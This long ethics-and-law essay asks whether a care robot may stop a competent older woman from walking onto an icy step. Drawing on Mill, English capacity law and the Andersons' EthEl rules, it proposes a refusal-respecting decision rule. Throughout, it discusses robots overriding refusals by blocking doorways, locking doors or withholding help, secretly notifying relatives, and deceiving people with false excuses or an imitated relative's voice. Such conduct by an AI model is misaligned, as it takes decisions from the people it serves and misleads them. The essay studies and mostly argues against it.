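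Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* presents Feinberg's view as a claim about what criminal law may prohibit. A robot blocking a doorway cannot fine or imprison anyone, so part of the objection to state coercion does not apply to it. But the robot has no authority of its own, and neither does a friend who grabs an older person's arm. People tolerate this from friends because they can shake off the hand and argue about it afterwards. Feinberg's objection applies to the robot to the extent that the older person cannot resist it and argue with it in the same way.

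### Would a better robot change the answer?

Dworkin finds two separate arguments in Mill, and a more accurate robot would weaken only one of them.

The first argument is utilitarian. Restraint is bad, so anyone who wants to impose it must justify it. The woman's walk affects only herself, so the only possible justification is her own good. But compulsion either fails to promote a person's good or does more harm than it prevents, so her own good is not a sufficient reason. Dworkin points out that the argument depends on this claim about compulsion. Mill supports the claim by arguing that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and that outsiders who interfere will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

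Today's robots fit that description, since most of their interventions would be needless. But a robot that had measured how she walked every day for a year might estimate her chance of slipping better than she could. It would then have better information than she had about her circumstances, but not about how much she enjoyed feeding the birds.

Critics have long disputed this claim. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen saw no proof that most adults know their own interests so well that compulsion could never help them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill gave the average person "too much of the psychology of a middle-aged man", with settled desires and a clear idea of what satisfies him. The woman fits that description better than most people, because she has had decades in the same house to find out what she likes. But she may be a less reliable judge of her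 own body, since her balance could have worsened faster than she has noticed.

Mill's other argument is that being able to choose is good for a person whether or not she chooses wisely, and that forcing her for her own good treats her as less than an independent adult. This argument would apply even if a robot could predict her fall perfectly. Followers of Immanuel Kant similarly argue that overriding her decision uses her as a means to her own welfare.

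A consequence engine can't easily take account of that argument. On Robohub, Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper as telling him that his robot could be called ethical in a limited sense because it takes account of one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions. Designers could add a penalty for blocking a competent person, but a large enough predicted harm would outweigh any finite penalty, whereas under Mill's second argument no amount of harm to that person should outweigh that person's own decision.

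### From the cooker to the locked door

*Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) describes how a robot's duties could expand. A home robot learns to recognise danger signs, such as a cooker left on or an overflowing bath, and warns the person. Its makers then let it turn the cooker off. Next it gently restrains the person from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. Sensors might lock the door when they try to leave their room, or a robot might follow them outside and guide them home. Sharkey and Sharkey call this a possible "slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics" and compare its end point to imprisonment without trial.

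They concede that some cases seem to favour the robot. If an older woman is about to walk into heavy traffic, it is hard to say that a robot shouldn't stop her. They reply that nobody can yet trust a robot to classify what is dangerous, and they imagine one that takes high-calorie food away from a woman to prevent obesity. But that worry would shrink as robots got better. A stronger reply is that the traffic case resembles Mill's bridge, because the woman presumably has not seen the cars and there may be no time to tell her, whereas the woman at the icy step has seen the ice.

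Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar who defends hard paternalism, distinguishes logical slippery-slope arguments from empirical ones. In the logical form, accepting one step commits a person to the next. This applies to a robot that blocks anyone whose predicted harm exceeds a limit, because only the limit separates the icy step from the chair and the chair from the cake, and someone can lower it. A robot that blocks a person only until she shows that she knows the danger stops intervening at that same point in every case.

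The empirical form of the slippery-slope argument is that people will take the next step even though they don't have to. Whether they do depends more on institutions than on logic, and the uneven record of physical restraint in care homes is not encouraging.

Sharkey and Sharkey also describe a home where the slide did not happen. Roger Orpwood and colleagues adapted a flat for one man with dementia after studying his behaviour and talking to his daughter and care workers. If he left the cooker or the taps on, the system turned them off, but he could override it. When he got up at night, the toilet light came on and a voice prompted him to go there. If he approached the front door at night, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. The system did not lock him in, but it alerted staff if he left. His sleep and continence improved.

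A man with dementia could override his cooker, so it would be strange to give a competent woman less control over her own back door. The use of his daughter's recorded voice is more doubtful, because he may have thought she was there, in which case the system influenced him by deceiving him. If the robot at the icy step imitated the woman's daughter, it would influence her through a false belief, without giving her any information about the ice.

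In 1972 Robert Perske, an American who wrote about people with intellectual disabilities, used the phrase "dignity of risk" for what such people lose when others remove every hazard from their lives. Ordinary life involves taking chances, and a person who is never allowed to take one is not living as an equal. Mill's argument protects adults with sound judgement, but Perske was defending people whose judgement others doubted, so the dignity of risk remains relevant if the woman's memory starts to fail.

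Perske's idea can also become an excuse for neglect. A care home that never salted its steps could claim to be respecting its residents' dignity. But the idea supports a resident's choice to go outside, and the home can respect that choice and still salt the steps.

### The case for stopping her

One defence of the robot is that people ask for this kind of protection. The woman may have bought the robot herself for that reason. Even Sharkey and Sharkey, in a separate chapter on rights and robot care, assume that society has a duty of care. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry distinguishes doing good to people at their request from doing it against their will.

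The request does change things, but how much depends on what she asked for. Someone who buys a robot to prevent accidents has probably agreed to warnings, to a hand if she stumbles, and perhaps to being stopped when she hasn't noticed something. This does not mean she has agreed to be stopped after saying no. Often someone else asks for the robot. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) discusses the tensions that arise between older people, professional carers and relatives when a care robot monitors someone at home. A worried daughter has a good reason to talk to her mother about the step, but her worry is not a substitute for her mother's consent.

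The robot also doesn't have to help with everything. Sharkey and Sharkey ask whether a robot should obey an older person who tells it to throw her off the balcony. It can refuse without restraining her, as a mountain guide can refuse to lead a climber into a storm. The robot could likewise decline to carry the bird seed across the ice. But if someone can move only with the machine's help, such as a person wearing a powered exoskeleton, refusing also restrains her, because she can't go anywhere if it won't walk.

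The next argument is that a fall can end her independence, so that stopping her today protects her freedom for years. The encyclopedia entry recognises this as a justification of its own: restricting someone's autonomy now in order to increase it in the long run. Invented numbers show how strong it can be. Suppose one icy trip in 100 ends in a fall, and one such fall in 20 puts her in a care home permanently. Each trip then carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending her life at home. If she could otherwise expect five more years there, about 1,826 days, each trip costs her on average

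1,826 / 2,000 ≈ 0.9 days

of independence. That is a high price for five minutes with the birds, and a hard paternalist could reasonably say so.

But the calculation is for an untreated icy step. If salt reduced the chance of a fall by nine-tenths, the average loss would drop to about two hours. A robot that could carry a bucket of grit would provide most of the benefit without blocking anyone. The calculation also counts a day when the robot keeps her indoors as a full day of independence, which she might dispute, and staying in harms her if she walks less and loses strength.

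Defenders of this argument sometimes cite Mill's one exception, contracts to sell oneself into slavery. He held that the law should not enforce them because they would end the freedom that justifies letting people choose. But the woman is only taking a small chance of losing some of her freedom, as people do when they ride horses or keep smoking. If the exception applied to her, it would cover much of ordinary life.

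Beauchamp and Childress offer a more limited defence from medical ethics. Pope quotes their argument that the duty to do good "does sometimes provide good reasons" for restricting even autonomous actions. A nurse may be right to stop a patient on a particularly bad night. But Pope notes that they defend only individual acts of hard paternalism, not policies. A robot's blocking rule is a policy, because it applies on every icy morning in every house where the robot works, and nobody considers the particular woman before it takes effect.

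Harm to other people is a different sort of reason, and Mill accepted it. If she were carrying her baby grandson down the step, the robot would have a reason to act that had nothing to do with her own good. The same is true of gas left on in a block of flats. But she is alone that morning, and the other people her fall would affect are her family, the ambulance crew and the taxpayer. Dworkin discusses a Rhode Island court that upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because injured riders might become a public expense, reasoning he considered very dubious. Applied to the woman, it would justify stopping her from doing almost anything that might lead to a hospital bill.

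Consent given in advance comes closest to justifying the robot's intervention. Suppose that in October, after a near miss, an older woman told the robot, "Don't let me out when the step is icy." In January she wants to go out. If the robot stops her and reminds her what she said, it is carrying out her instruction, so the block is not paternalistic. Dworkin makes a similar point about laws limiting the working week. When workers want shorter hours but can't get them without a rule that binds everyone, the rule gives effect to their judgement rather than overriding it.

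Then she says, "I know what I said. I want to go." Both instructions come from the same competent person, but Mill gives a reason to follow the later one. As Dworkin quotes him, the presumption that people are the best judges of their own interests is strongest when they judge from present experience, and weakest when they try to bind themselves irrevocably for the future. In January she can see the ice, the daylight and the empty feeder. The October instruction would matter much more if she were delirious with an infection, because it would then be the best evidence of what she wanted.

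### A court decides about another woman of 82

English law has faced a similar conflict. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions for adults in England and Wales who cannot make their own. It requires people to assume that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise choice alone does not prove that she lacks it. 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012) describes how a judge applied these principles to a woman known as KK.

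KK was 82, with Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. The local authority had placed her in a nursing home, and she wanted to go back to her bungalow. An independent psychiatrist and all the professionals involved agreed that she lacked the capacity to decide where to live. Part of their evidence was that she had used her emergency call service 1,097 times in about six months at home.

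Mr Justice Baker read her statement, heard her speak in court and disagreed with all of them. He found that she understood the main points: she needed carers four times a day, might be lonely, and would be at greater physical risk alone at night. She did not have to grasp every detail. She told the court that if she fell over and died on the floor, "then I die on the floor". He took this as evidence that she had weighed the danger. He also thought her decision to skip some daily visits to her bungalow because of bad weather showed that she could consider information and act on it.

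The robot could use similar evidence. If its records showed that the woman stayed in on the worst mornings and went out on others, that would suggest she took the ice into account.

Baker warned of what judges call the "protection imperative", the pull that professionals feel toward whatever outcome keeps a vulnerable person safe. It can lead them to conclude that someone lacks capacity because she gives less weight to safety than they do. A robot would make the same mistake if its software classed everyone who walked on after a warning as confused, because it would never count a refusal as competent. Baker was just as wary of the opposite bias, sympathy for KK's wish to go home.

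He also found that the authority had given her the wrong choice, because it hadn't told her what support she could have at home. She was comparing the nursing home with a bungalow and little help, when the authority should have let her compare it with a return home "with all practicable support". Someone facing an icy step is likewise entitled to choose between staying in and going out with the step salted, a rail to hold and boots that grip, and a robot that only blocks the doorway doesn't offer that choice.

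Capacity in this law relates to one decision at one time. Baker said that KK's capacity could deteriorate and probably would. Courts sometimes accept risks even when deciding on a person's behalf. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection judge backs trial period of 92-year-old being cared for* reports a 2022 best-interests case in which the judge approved a trial period at home for a 92-year-old woman against the council's wishes, calling it "a manageable risk".

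### Does a robot in a doorway restrain her?

If the woman lacked capacity, the robot's intervention would almost certainly count as restraint. Under section 6 of the Act, a carer restrains a person by using or threatening force to make her do something she resists, or by restricting her liberty of movement, whether or not she resists. The robot could therefore restrain her without touching her, even if she did not protest. The Act's explanatory notes give pulling someone away from the road and fastening a seat belt as examples of restraint. The closest comparison is a locked front door, which Care England's *Care Planning Tool* treats as restraint for any resident who has no key or code.

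Restraint can still be lawful, but according to *Deprivation of liberty* (Ruck Keene, 2026), a barrister's summary of the law, it must be in the person's best interests, necessary to prevent harm to her, and proportionate to that harm. Under section 6, proportionality depends on both how likely the harm is and how serious it is, so a robot's false alarm rate would be relevant in court. It would be hard to justify anything more than a brief stop with a predictor that is usually wrong. Section 6 does not cover danger to other people, which Ruck Keene places under the common law, the part of English law that judges have developed.

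The conditions are hard to apply to a robot because they depend on what a carer reasonably believes. According to Kent County Council's *Summary of Counsel advice on the use of restraint*, the carer must also take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity for the particular decision. Someone could set up the robot in October, believing that she was confused, and be miles away in January when it stopped her. They would have formed no belief about whether she could make that morning's decision, so it is unclear whose act the section would protect.

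Section 6 does not protect a competent woman, because it limits a power that exists only over people who lack capacity. Local Government Lawyer's *Powers of restraint* explains that staff ordinarily get their legal power to restrain such people from the Act. In the case it discusses, a court awarded £750 for assault and battery and £22,500 for personal injury after an unlawful restraint.

The ordinary law is less clear about a robot that only stands in her way. If it took hold of her arm against her will, whoever was responsible for it could face a claim for battery. But English judges decided in *Bird v Jones* (1845) that blocking someone's way in one direction is not false imprisonment if she can leave in another. Blocking the back door may therefore not be false imprisonment if the front door is open. The law would regulate the same block more explicitly if she were confused. In practice,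 she could protect herself by ordering the robot to move or switching it off, if its maker had allowed her to.

Repeated blocking may deprive her of her liberty, which human rights law restricts more tightly than brief restraint. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court changed the test for deprivation of liberty. Sales and Simler (2026), in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, list three elements: confinement in a restricted space for a material period of time, lack of valid consent, and state responsibility. Stopping her in a doorway for a few seconds would not meet this test, and neither would blocking by a robot that a daughter had bought and set up without any public body's involvement.

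Suppose instead that a council supplied the robot and it turned her back from every outside door all winter. Under the 2014 ruling that the court has now rejected, a person who lacked capacity was deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. This was so even if they were content, since "a gilded cage is still a cage", as Baroness Hale put it. Courts now look at many factors together. The government's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) lists among them locked doors, the duration and effects of the restrictions, and whether the person objects. It also explains that restrictions must be greater in a person's own home than elsewhere to count as a deprivation of liberty. Attempts to leave are one sign of objection, so the robot's log of the times it blocked her could become evidence that she objected.

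### Without a capacity test

All of this depends on distinguishing people who have capacity from those who don't. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Britain ratified in 2009, casts doubt on that distinction. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states may not take away a person's right to decide based on a test of mental capacity. It objected that such tests are applied mainly to disabled people and assume that assessors can accurately judge what goes on in someone's mind. The committee said that states should support people in making decisions, and that if real efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests.

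A robot cannot carry out a capacity test, so if it had to enforce one, it would probably rely on the woman's diagnosis or age. An advantage of the committee's approach is that the robot would ask everyone whether they want to go ahead and what help they would accept.

The hard case is a woman who believes in midwinter that it is July and sets off barefoot to sunbathe. English law would probably allow a proportionate intervention to stop her because she lacks capacity for that decision. The committee's approach could allow it too, because she wants a warm garden and the best interpretation of her wishes is that she would not choose to lie down in the frost. This is close to Mill's reason for seizing the man on the bridge. The two approaches differ if she understands that it is winter, forgets, and keeps going back to the door because being outside calms her. An English carer may then weigh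 her best interests and keep her in. The committee would give priority to her wish to be outside, so a carer might have to find her a coat and go with her.

The 2026 judgment moves slightly in that direction, because a person who lacks legal capacity may now be able to accept her living arrangements by expressing her wishes and feelings. But it concerned the European Convention on Human Rights, and England keeps its capacity test. The change also removes some formal checks when the person seems content. Carers will have to be sure that her contentment is real and not the result of sedation, or of learning that the robot always overrides her.

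### Which interventions are paternalistic

The table below sorts the robot's options by Dworkin's conditions and the soft view of when an interference is justified. This assumes that the people who set up the robot were thinking of the woman's welfare, and that she is competent throughout.

| What the robot does | Paternalistic? | Acceptable on the soft view? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her about the ice | No, she can still go | Yes |
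| Offers to salt the step or walk beside her | No, she can decline | Yes |
| Blocks her briefly because she hasn't heard the warning | Yes, mildly | Yes, until she shows that she knows |
| Blocks her because she asked it to in October | No, she has consented | Yes, until she changes her mind |
| Blocks her after she has said she knows and is going | Yes | No |
| Locks the door or hides her boots | Yes | No |
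| Tells her, falsely, that the door is broken | Yes | No |
| Catches her when she slips | No, if she agreed to it | Yes |
| Stops her because she is carrying a baby | No, if it acts for the baby | A question of harm to others |

Catching a competent older woman as she falls is like stopping the man in Mill's example who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. The harm is close to certain, there is no time to warn her, and she doesn't want to hit the ground. But if she has told the robot never to touch her, even catching her goes against her decision.

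Some options don't fit neatly into the table. A robot that repeats its warning every minute leaves her free to go, but she may give up on going just to have some peace. The robot can also phone her daughter without stopping her from going, which is a service if she agreed to the call. If it phones secretly, it breaches her privacy for her own good, and she may stop going out because she knows her daughter will ring.

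## A decision rule that counts refusal

The woman at the icy step has told the robot that she knows about the ice and is going anyway. Her answer can change what the robot does only if its decision rule takes refusals into account. The e-puck rescuer's rule did not, and the NAO's formula ignored a person's orders whenever the robot predicted harm to that person. The medicine-reminding robot that Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson built did give a refusal some weight.

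### Four refused treatments

The reminder system got its rule from MedEthEx, an earlier program that advised doctors and nurses. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the program, which dealt with a single kind of dilemma. A competent adult has turned down a treatment, and the health worker, who cannot force it, must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

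The program scores both options, trying again and accepting the refusal, on three duties. Scores for avoiding harm and doing good range from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (fully satisfied). On respect for autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A fully autonomous decision requires the patient to understand enough about the illness and what will happen without treatment. The patient must also be reasonably free of outside pressure, such as from relatives or a lack of money, and of inner pressure, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears.

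Ethicists' verdicts on four cases served as the training data. Each cell gives the score for trying again, then the score for accepting.

| Refusal | Avoid harm | Do good | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, refused on long-held religious grounds | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
| Medicine that only eases symptoms, refused because of false rumours | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
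| Chemotherapy offering a few more months, refused by a patient convinced he has no cancer | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, refused out of what the doctor takes to be depression | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

The program then searched for a rule that reproduced all four verdicts and rejected their opposites. The rule it found subtracts one option's scores from the other's and prefers the first option if any row of the next table is true.

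| Avoid harm | Do good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference | Any difference | Ahead by at least 3 |
| Behind by at most 1 | Behind by at most 3 | Behind by at most 1 |
| Ahead by at least 1 | Any difference | Behind by at most 2 |
| Any difference | Ahead by at least 3 | Behind by at most 2 |

In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores 4 points worse on both harm and benefit, but 3 points better on autonomy. Under the top row, it is the right choice even though the patient will probably die.

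The dilemma has 18 versions, because harm and benefit can each be absent, moderate or serious, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. The rule calls for accepting the refusal in 11 versions and trying again in 7. The 11 are the nine fully autonomous refusals and two others, in which no harm is at stake and the benefit is at most moderate.

Four cases are very few, and one of the people who supplied the verdicts was on the team. But there are only 18 versions in all, so readers can check every answer. The autonomy score is a bigger weakness, because a person has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous before the program can weigh it. In the surgery case, the doctor explains the refusal as a symptom. If doctors often do that, few refusals will get the top score.

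### One dose of medicine

The Andersons called their reminder system EthEl, short for ethical elder care. It used the rule from MedEthEx but replaced trying again with notifying an overseer. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they describe putting the rule on a NAO robot. It could find the patient, bring her the medicine, talk with her and e-mail the overseer, usually a doctor.

For each medicine, the overseer enters when it is due, the most harm missing it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good it could do, and how long before that benefit is lost. As the hours pass, the scores for reminding or notifying rise, and those for leaving her alone fall. The robot reminds her when reminding becomes the preferred option. If she refuses, it accepts her refusal until notifying becomes preferred.

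Suppose a heart tablet is due at noon, and missing it could do serious harm (2) by midnight. She refuses it. If the scores change at a steady rate, then t hours after noon, notifying is ahead on harm by

2 × 2 × t / 12 = t / 3

because one option gains as much as the other loses. The rule requires a lead of 1, which notifying reaches after three hours, so the robot e-mails the doctor at 3 pm. The same sum gives very different results for other medicines, all due at noon and with a 12-hour limit:

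| Medicine | Most harm from missing it | Most good from taking it | E-mail to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tablet | 2 | 1 | 3 pm |
| Blood-pressure tablet | 1 | 1 | 6 pm |
| Painkiller | 0 | 2 | 9 pm |
| Vitamin | 0 | 1 | Never |

The times depend on details a patient would never see. If the scores moved only in whole steps, as in the training cases, the e-mail about the heart tablet would be sent at 6 pm instead of 3 pm.

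This calculation does not depend on why she refused. In Scientific American, the robot's rule is to challenge the patient whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would badly neglect her welfare. The 2006 version also required that the refusal not be fully autonomous, which protected the religious patient. If the robot had scored this patient's refusal as fully autonomous on the 2006 scale, notifying would have been 3 points behind on autonomy, and no row of the table allows that. The robot could therefore notify the doctor only by treating every refusal as less than fully autonomous, even though the Andersons assumed that the patient was competent.

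Its strongest response is still fairly mild. An e-mail brings in a person who can talk to her, and she can go on refusing.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later tested a broader system in a simulated and a real eldercare robot. Dennis and Fisher describe an earlier version that chose among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient and notifying an overseer. In its table of duties, a reminder did not violate autonomy, a warning was a minor violation and a notification was a serious one.

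The Andersons and Berenz suggest that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. In the survey by Vanderelst and Willems, a woman called Annie refuses her medication, and respondents say what a robot would be permitted to do, depending on the effect on her health. Even if they all agreed, the survey would only show what most people would allow a robot to do to Annie, and she might want something else.

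In the Andersons' approach, the doctor often makes the final decision. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) considers a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the doctor has told the robot to contact her when the patient drinks heavily, it should contact her instead of fetching the wine. That is reasonable if the wine would react dangerously with his medicines and he doesn't know. If he does know, the doctor has made a decision that was his to make.

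### What a consequence engine would need

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) includes a question for students about whether a robot should stop an older person who wants to walk around the house despite some risk of falling. A rescue robot could only block the person or let them walk, because its candidate actions included little except blocking. An engine designed to respect refusal would also need to simulate speaking, asking, walking alongside the person, removing the hazard and calling someone.

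In Vanderelst and Winfield's design, if every simulated action turns out badly, the ethical layer can send that result back to the module that generates actions. If opening a door would hit someone, for example, the module can add the option of warning them before opening it.

The engine would also need a record of what the person has said, which a simulator cannot supply. Dennis and Fisher propose separate modules that each gather evidence on one ethical matter, and an arbiter that decides between them. One module could predict falls while another found out what the person wanted and how strongly. For each hazard, the record would include what the robot told her, her reply, and the conditions at the time. "I know about the ice" would count as an informed refusal for the ice, but not for a handrail that came loose later.

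The arbiter could then use a rule like this:

1. If someone else is in danger, choose by predicted harm in the ordinary way.
2. If the record holds an informed refusal for this hazard, remove blocking from the list, along with any help she has declined.
3. If it holds no answer and there is time, tell her about the hazard and ask whether she wants to go on.
4. If there is no time, block her, and move aside as soon as she shows that she knows.
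5. From whatever remains, choose the action with the least predicted harm to her. This may be doing nothing.

The numbers in this example are invented. She has a 5% chance of falling if the robot does nothing, 2% if it walks beside her, 0.5% if she waits while it salts the step, and 0.2% if it blocks the door. An engine that only minimises harm blocks the door, whatever she has said. Under this rule, once she has said that she knows the risk and is going anyway, the robot offers to salt the step. If she won't wait, it walks beside her. If she refuses that too, it lets her go alone, with a 5% risk of falling.

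The second step rules out blocking instead of penalising it, so no predicted harm can make it an option again. The top row of the MedEthEx table works the same way, since a big enough lead on autonomy decides the choice whatever the harm.

A model checker could easily cover this rule. Suppose the arbiter's choice depends on whether she knows about the hazard, whether she has said yes, no or nothing, whether there is time to ask, whether anything has changed since she answered, and whether anyone else is at risk. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 situations. Each of the six actions may or may not be possible, which gives 48 × 64 = 3,072 cases, far fewer than the 1.7 million that the checker examined for the NAO. The checker could prove that the robot never blocks her over a hazard she knows about and has chosen to face, unless someone else is in danger. The proof would cover only what the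 robot has recorded, so it would not help if the robot had misheard her.

The list should also include refusing to help. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023: Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (2023) discusses a robot that turns down requests with harmful implications. For example, a resident might ask it to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. The robot should tell him why it won't and suggest an alternative if it can. If he can't get to the bag himself, refusing comes close to taking the cigarettes away, much like an exoskeleton that won't walk, so the rule should treat it as a form of blocking.

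### 2.7 metres

EthEl had hours to work with, while a robot near a hazard has seconds. Suppose a woman walks at 0.6 metres per second. The engine needs one cycle (1 second) to detect the danger, the warning takes 2 seconds, and she needs 1.5 seconds to reply. By then she has walked

0.6 × (1 + 2 + 1.5) = 2.7 metres.

If the robot detects the danger only when she is 2 metres from it, she reaches it after 3.3 seconds, in the middle of her reply. The warning ends when she has 20 cm left. She needs about 18 cm to stop, by the pendulum formula, so she could barely stop in time if she reacted instantly. The robot has time to warn her, but not to hear her answer and act on it.

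| Walking speed | Distance she covers before the robot has her answer | Time to reach a hazard 2 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 1.4 m | 6.7 s |
| 0.6 m/s | 2.7 m | 3.3 s |
| 0.8 m/s | 3.6 m | 2.5 s |
| 1.2 m/s | 5.4 m | 1.7 s |

With a range of 2 metres, the robot would have time to consult only the slowest walker. Under the fourth step of the rule, it would block faster walkers without asking, though they are probably the steadiest on their feet.

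A longer look-ahead gives everyone time to answer. The e-pucks' 10 seconds would be enough at any speed if the robot could sense the hazard from far enough away. Longer predictions also produce more false alarms, so designers could use a long look-ahead to decide when to speak and a short one to decide when to block.

The robot may also need to be in position in case she doesn't answer. If it takes 4 seconds to reach the doorway and sets off as it starts to speak, it arrives 5 seconds after the cycle began, when she has walked 3 metres. It should wait beside the doorway, because standing in it would block her while the robot is still asking what she wants.

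Shorter warnings also help. Saying "Ice!" takes about half a second, which cuts the exchange from 4.5 seconds to 3 and the distance from 2.7 metres to 1.8. Even a robot with a 2-metre range could then get an answer in time.

For recurring hazards, the robot can avoid the problem by asking beforehand. At breakfast it could say that the step is icy and ask whether she wants it salted. If she says she'll manage, the robot has her answer on record before she puts her coat on, and the engine only has to look it up. Most dangers in a home recur, since the stairs, the rug and the back step stay where they are. Sudden hazards, such as a glass that has just smashed on the kitchen floor, are the difficult cases.

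### When the answer is in doubt

One objection is that a robot can't tell whether an older person has the capacity to decide. A designer might add a test for confusion, based on the person's speech or habits. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who refuse help don't understand the danger, and the test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would flag 40 confused people and 95 competent ones, so about 70% of the people the robot overruled would have been entitled to decide.

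The rule requires no such test and treats her answer as valid, much as the law presumes capacity. Some confused people will say "I know, I'll be careful" fluently, and the robot will let them go. It can still walk beside them, salt the step or catch them, and it can raise the question of capacity with someone who knows them. If that person talks to them and finds that they can't make a particular decision, the finding could be recorded for that hazard, with a review date. Anyone who adopts the rule has to accept that it will allow some injuries that a robot that always blocked would prevent.

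Silence is harder to interpret. She may not have heard, may be thinking, may have lost her speech after a stroke, or may not talk to robots. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a similar problem. A care-home resident puts off a medication reminder once and acknowledges the next one, but the robot detects that he hasn't taken the medicine. He may have refused or forgotten again. One option is to remind him again, suggesting that he take the medicine but leaving the choice to him.

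A second reminder is a good response when there are hours to spare. As she walks to the step, the robot could try a light or a louder voice and count what she does as an answer. If she slows down and takes hold of the rail, she knows about the ice. If she walks on at the same pace looking at her phone, she probably doesn't, and a brief stop is easier to justify. She could also tell the robot in advance that she hears its warnings and won't answer them.

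People could also exploit a fixed rule. A relative who wants her to go out could answer for her, so the robot would have to recognise her voice. A manufacturer could treat the record as a waiver and have the robot recite long warnings mainly to get her to say yes. And she might start saying "I know" without listening, as people click through notices on websites. Asking again only when something has changed would help with this last problem and keep the robot from wearing her down with questions. The Andersons count reminding a patient too often as a violation of her autonomy.

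### Standards for care robots

Published codes support respecting refusal, but they are much less specific than this rule. *Applying Ethical Canvas For HRI Applications* (2020) quotes a proposed code of ethics for human-robot interaction based on respect for persons, including their autonomy and their "bodily and mental integrity". It adds that such codes give researchers limited practical help in designing a robot.

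The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016, is a guide to designing robots ethically. Designers who follow it look for ethical hazards, such as deception and loss of privacy, as well as physical ones. Overriding competent people would fit among the ethical hazards, but a guide of this kind leaves the designer to decide when a robot may block someone's action.

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, mainly covers injuries that the robot itself might cause. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, propose "do no harm" as a basic principle for healthcare robots, though they warn that it is difficult to build in. If the principle covers only harm that the robot causes, the robot has a reason to stay out of the doorway, where she might trip over it, but no reason to keep her off the ice. If it also covers harm that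 the robot fails to prevent, it restores Asimov's "through inaction" clause and again conflicts with her refusal.

The 2021 standard IEEE 7001 may be the most useful to her. It sets levels of transparency for different groups, including the people who use a robot. At one of the higher levels, a user can ask the robot why it has just done something, and at the next level, what it would do in a given situation. At that level, she could ask in October what the robot would do if she went out to the bird feeder on an icy morning. If she didn't like the answer, she could have the robot's behavior changed before the first frost.
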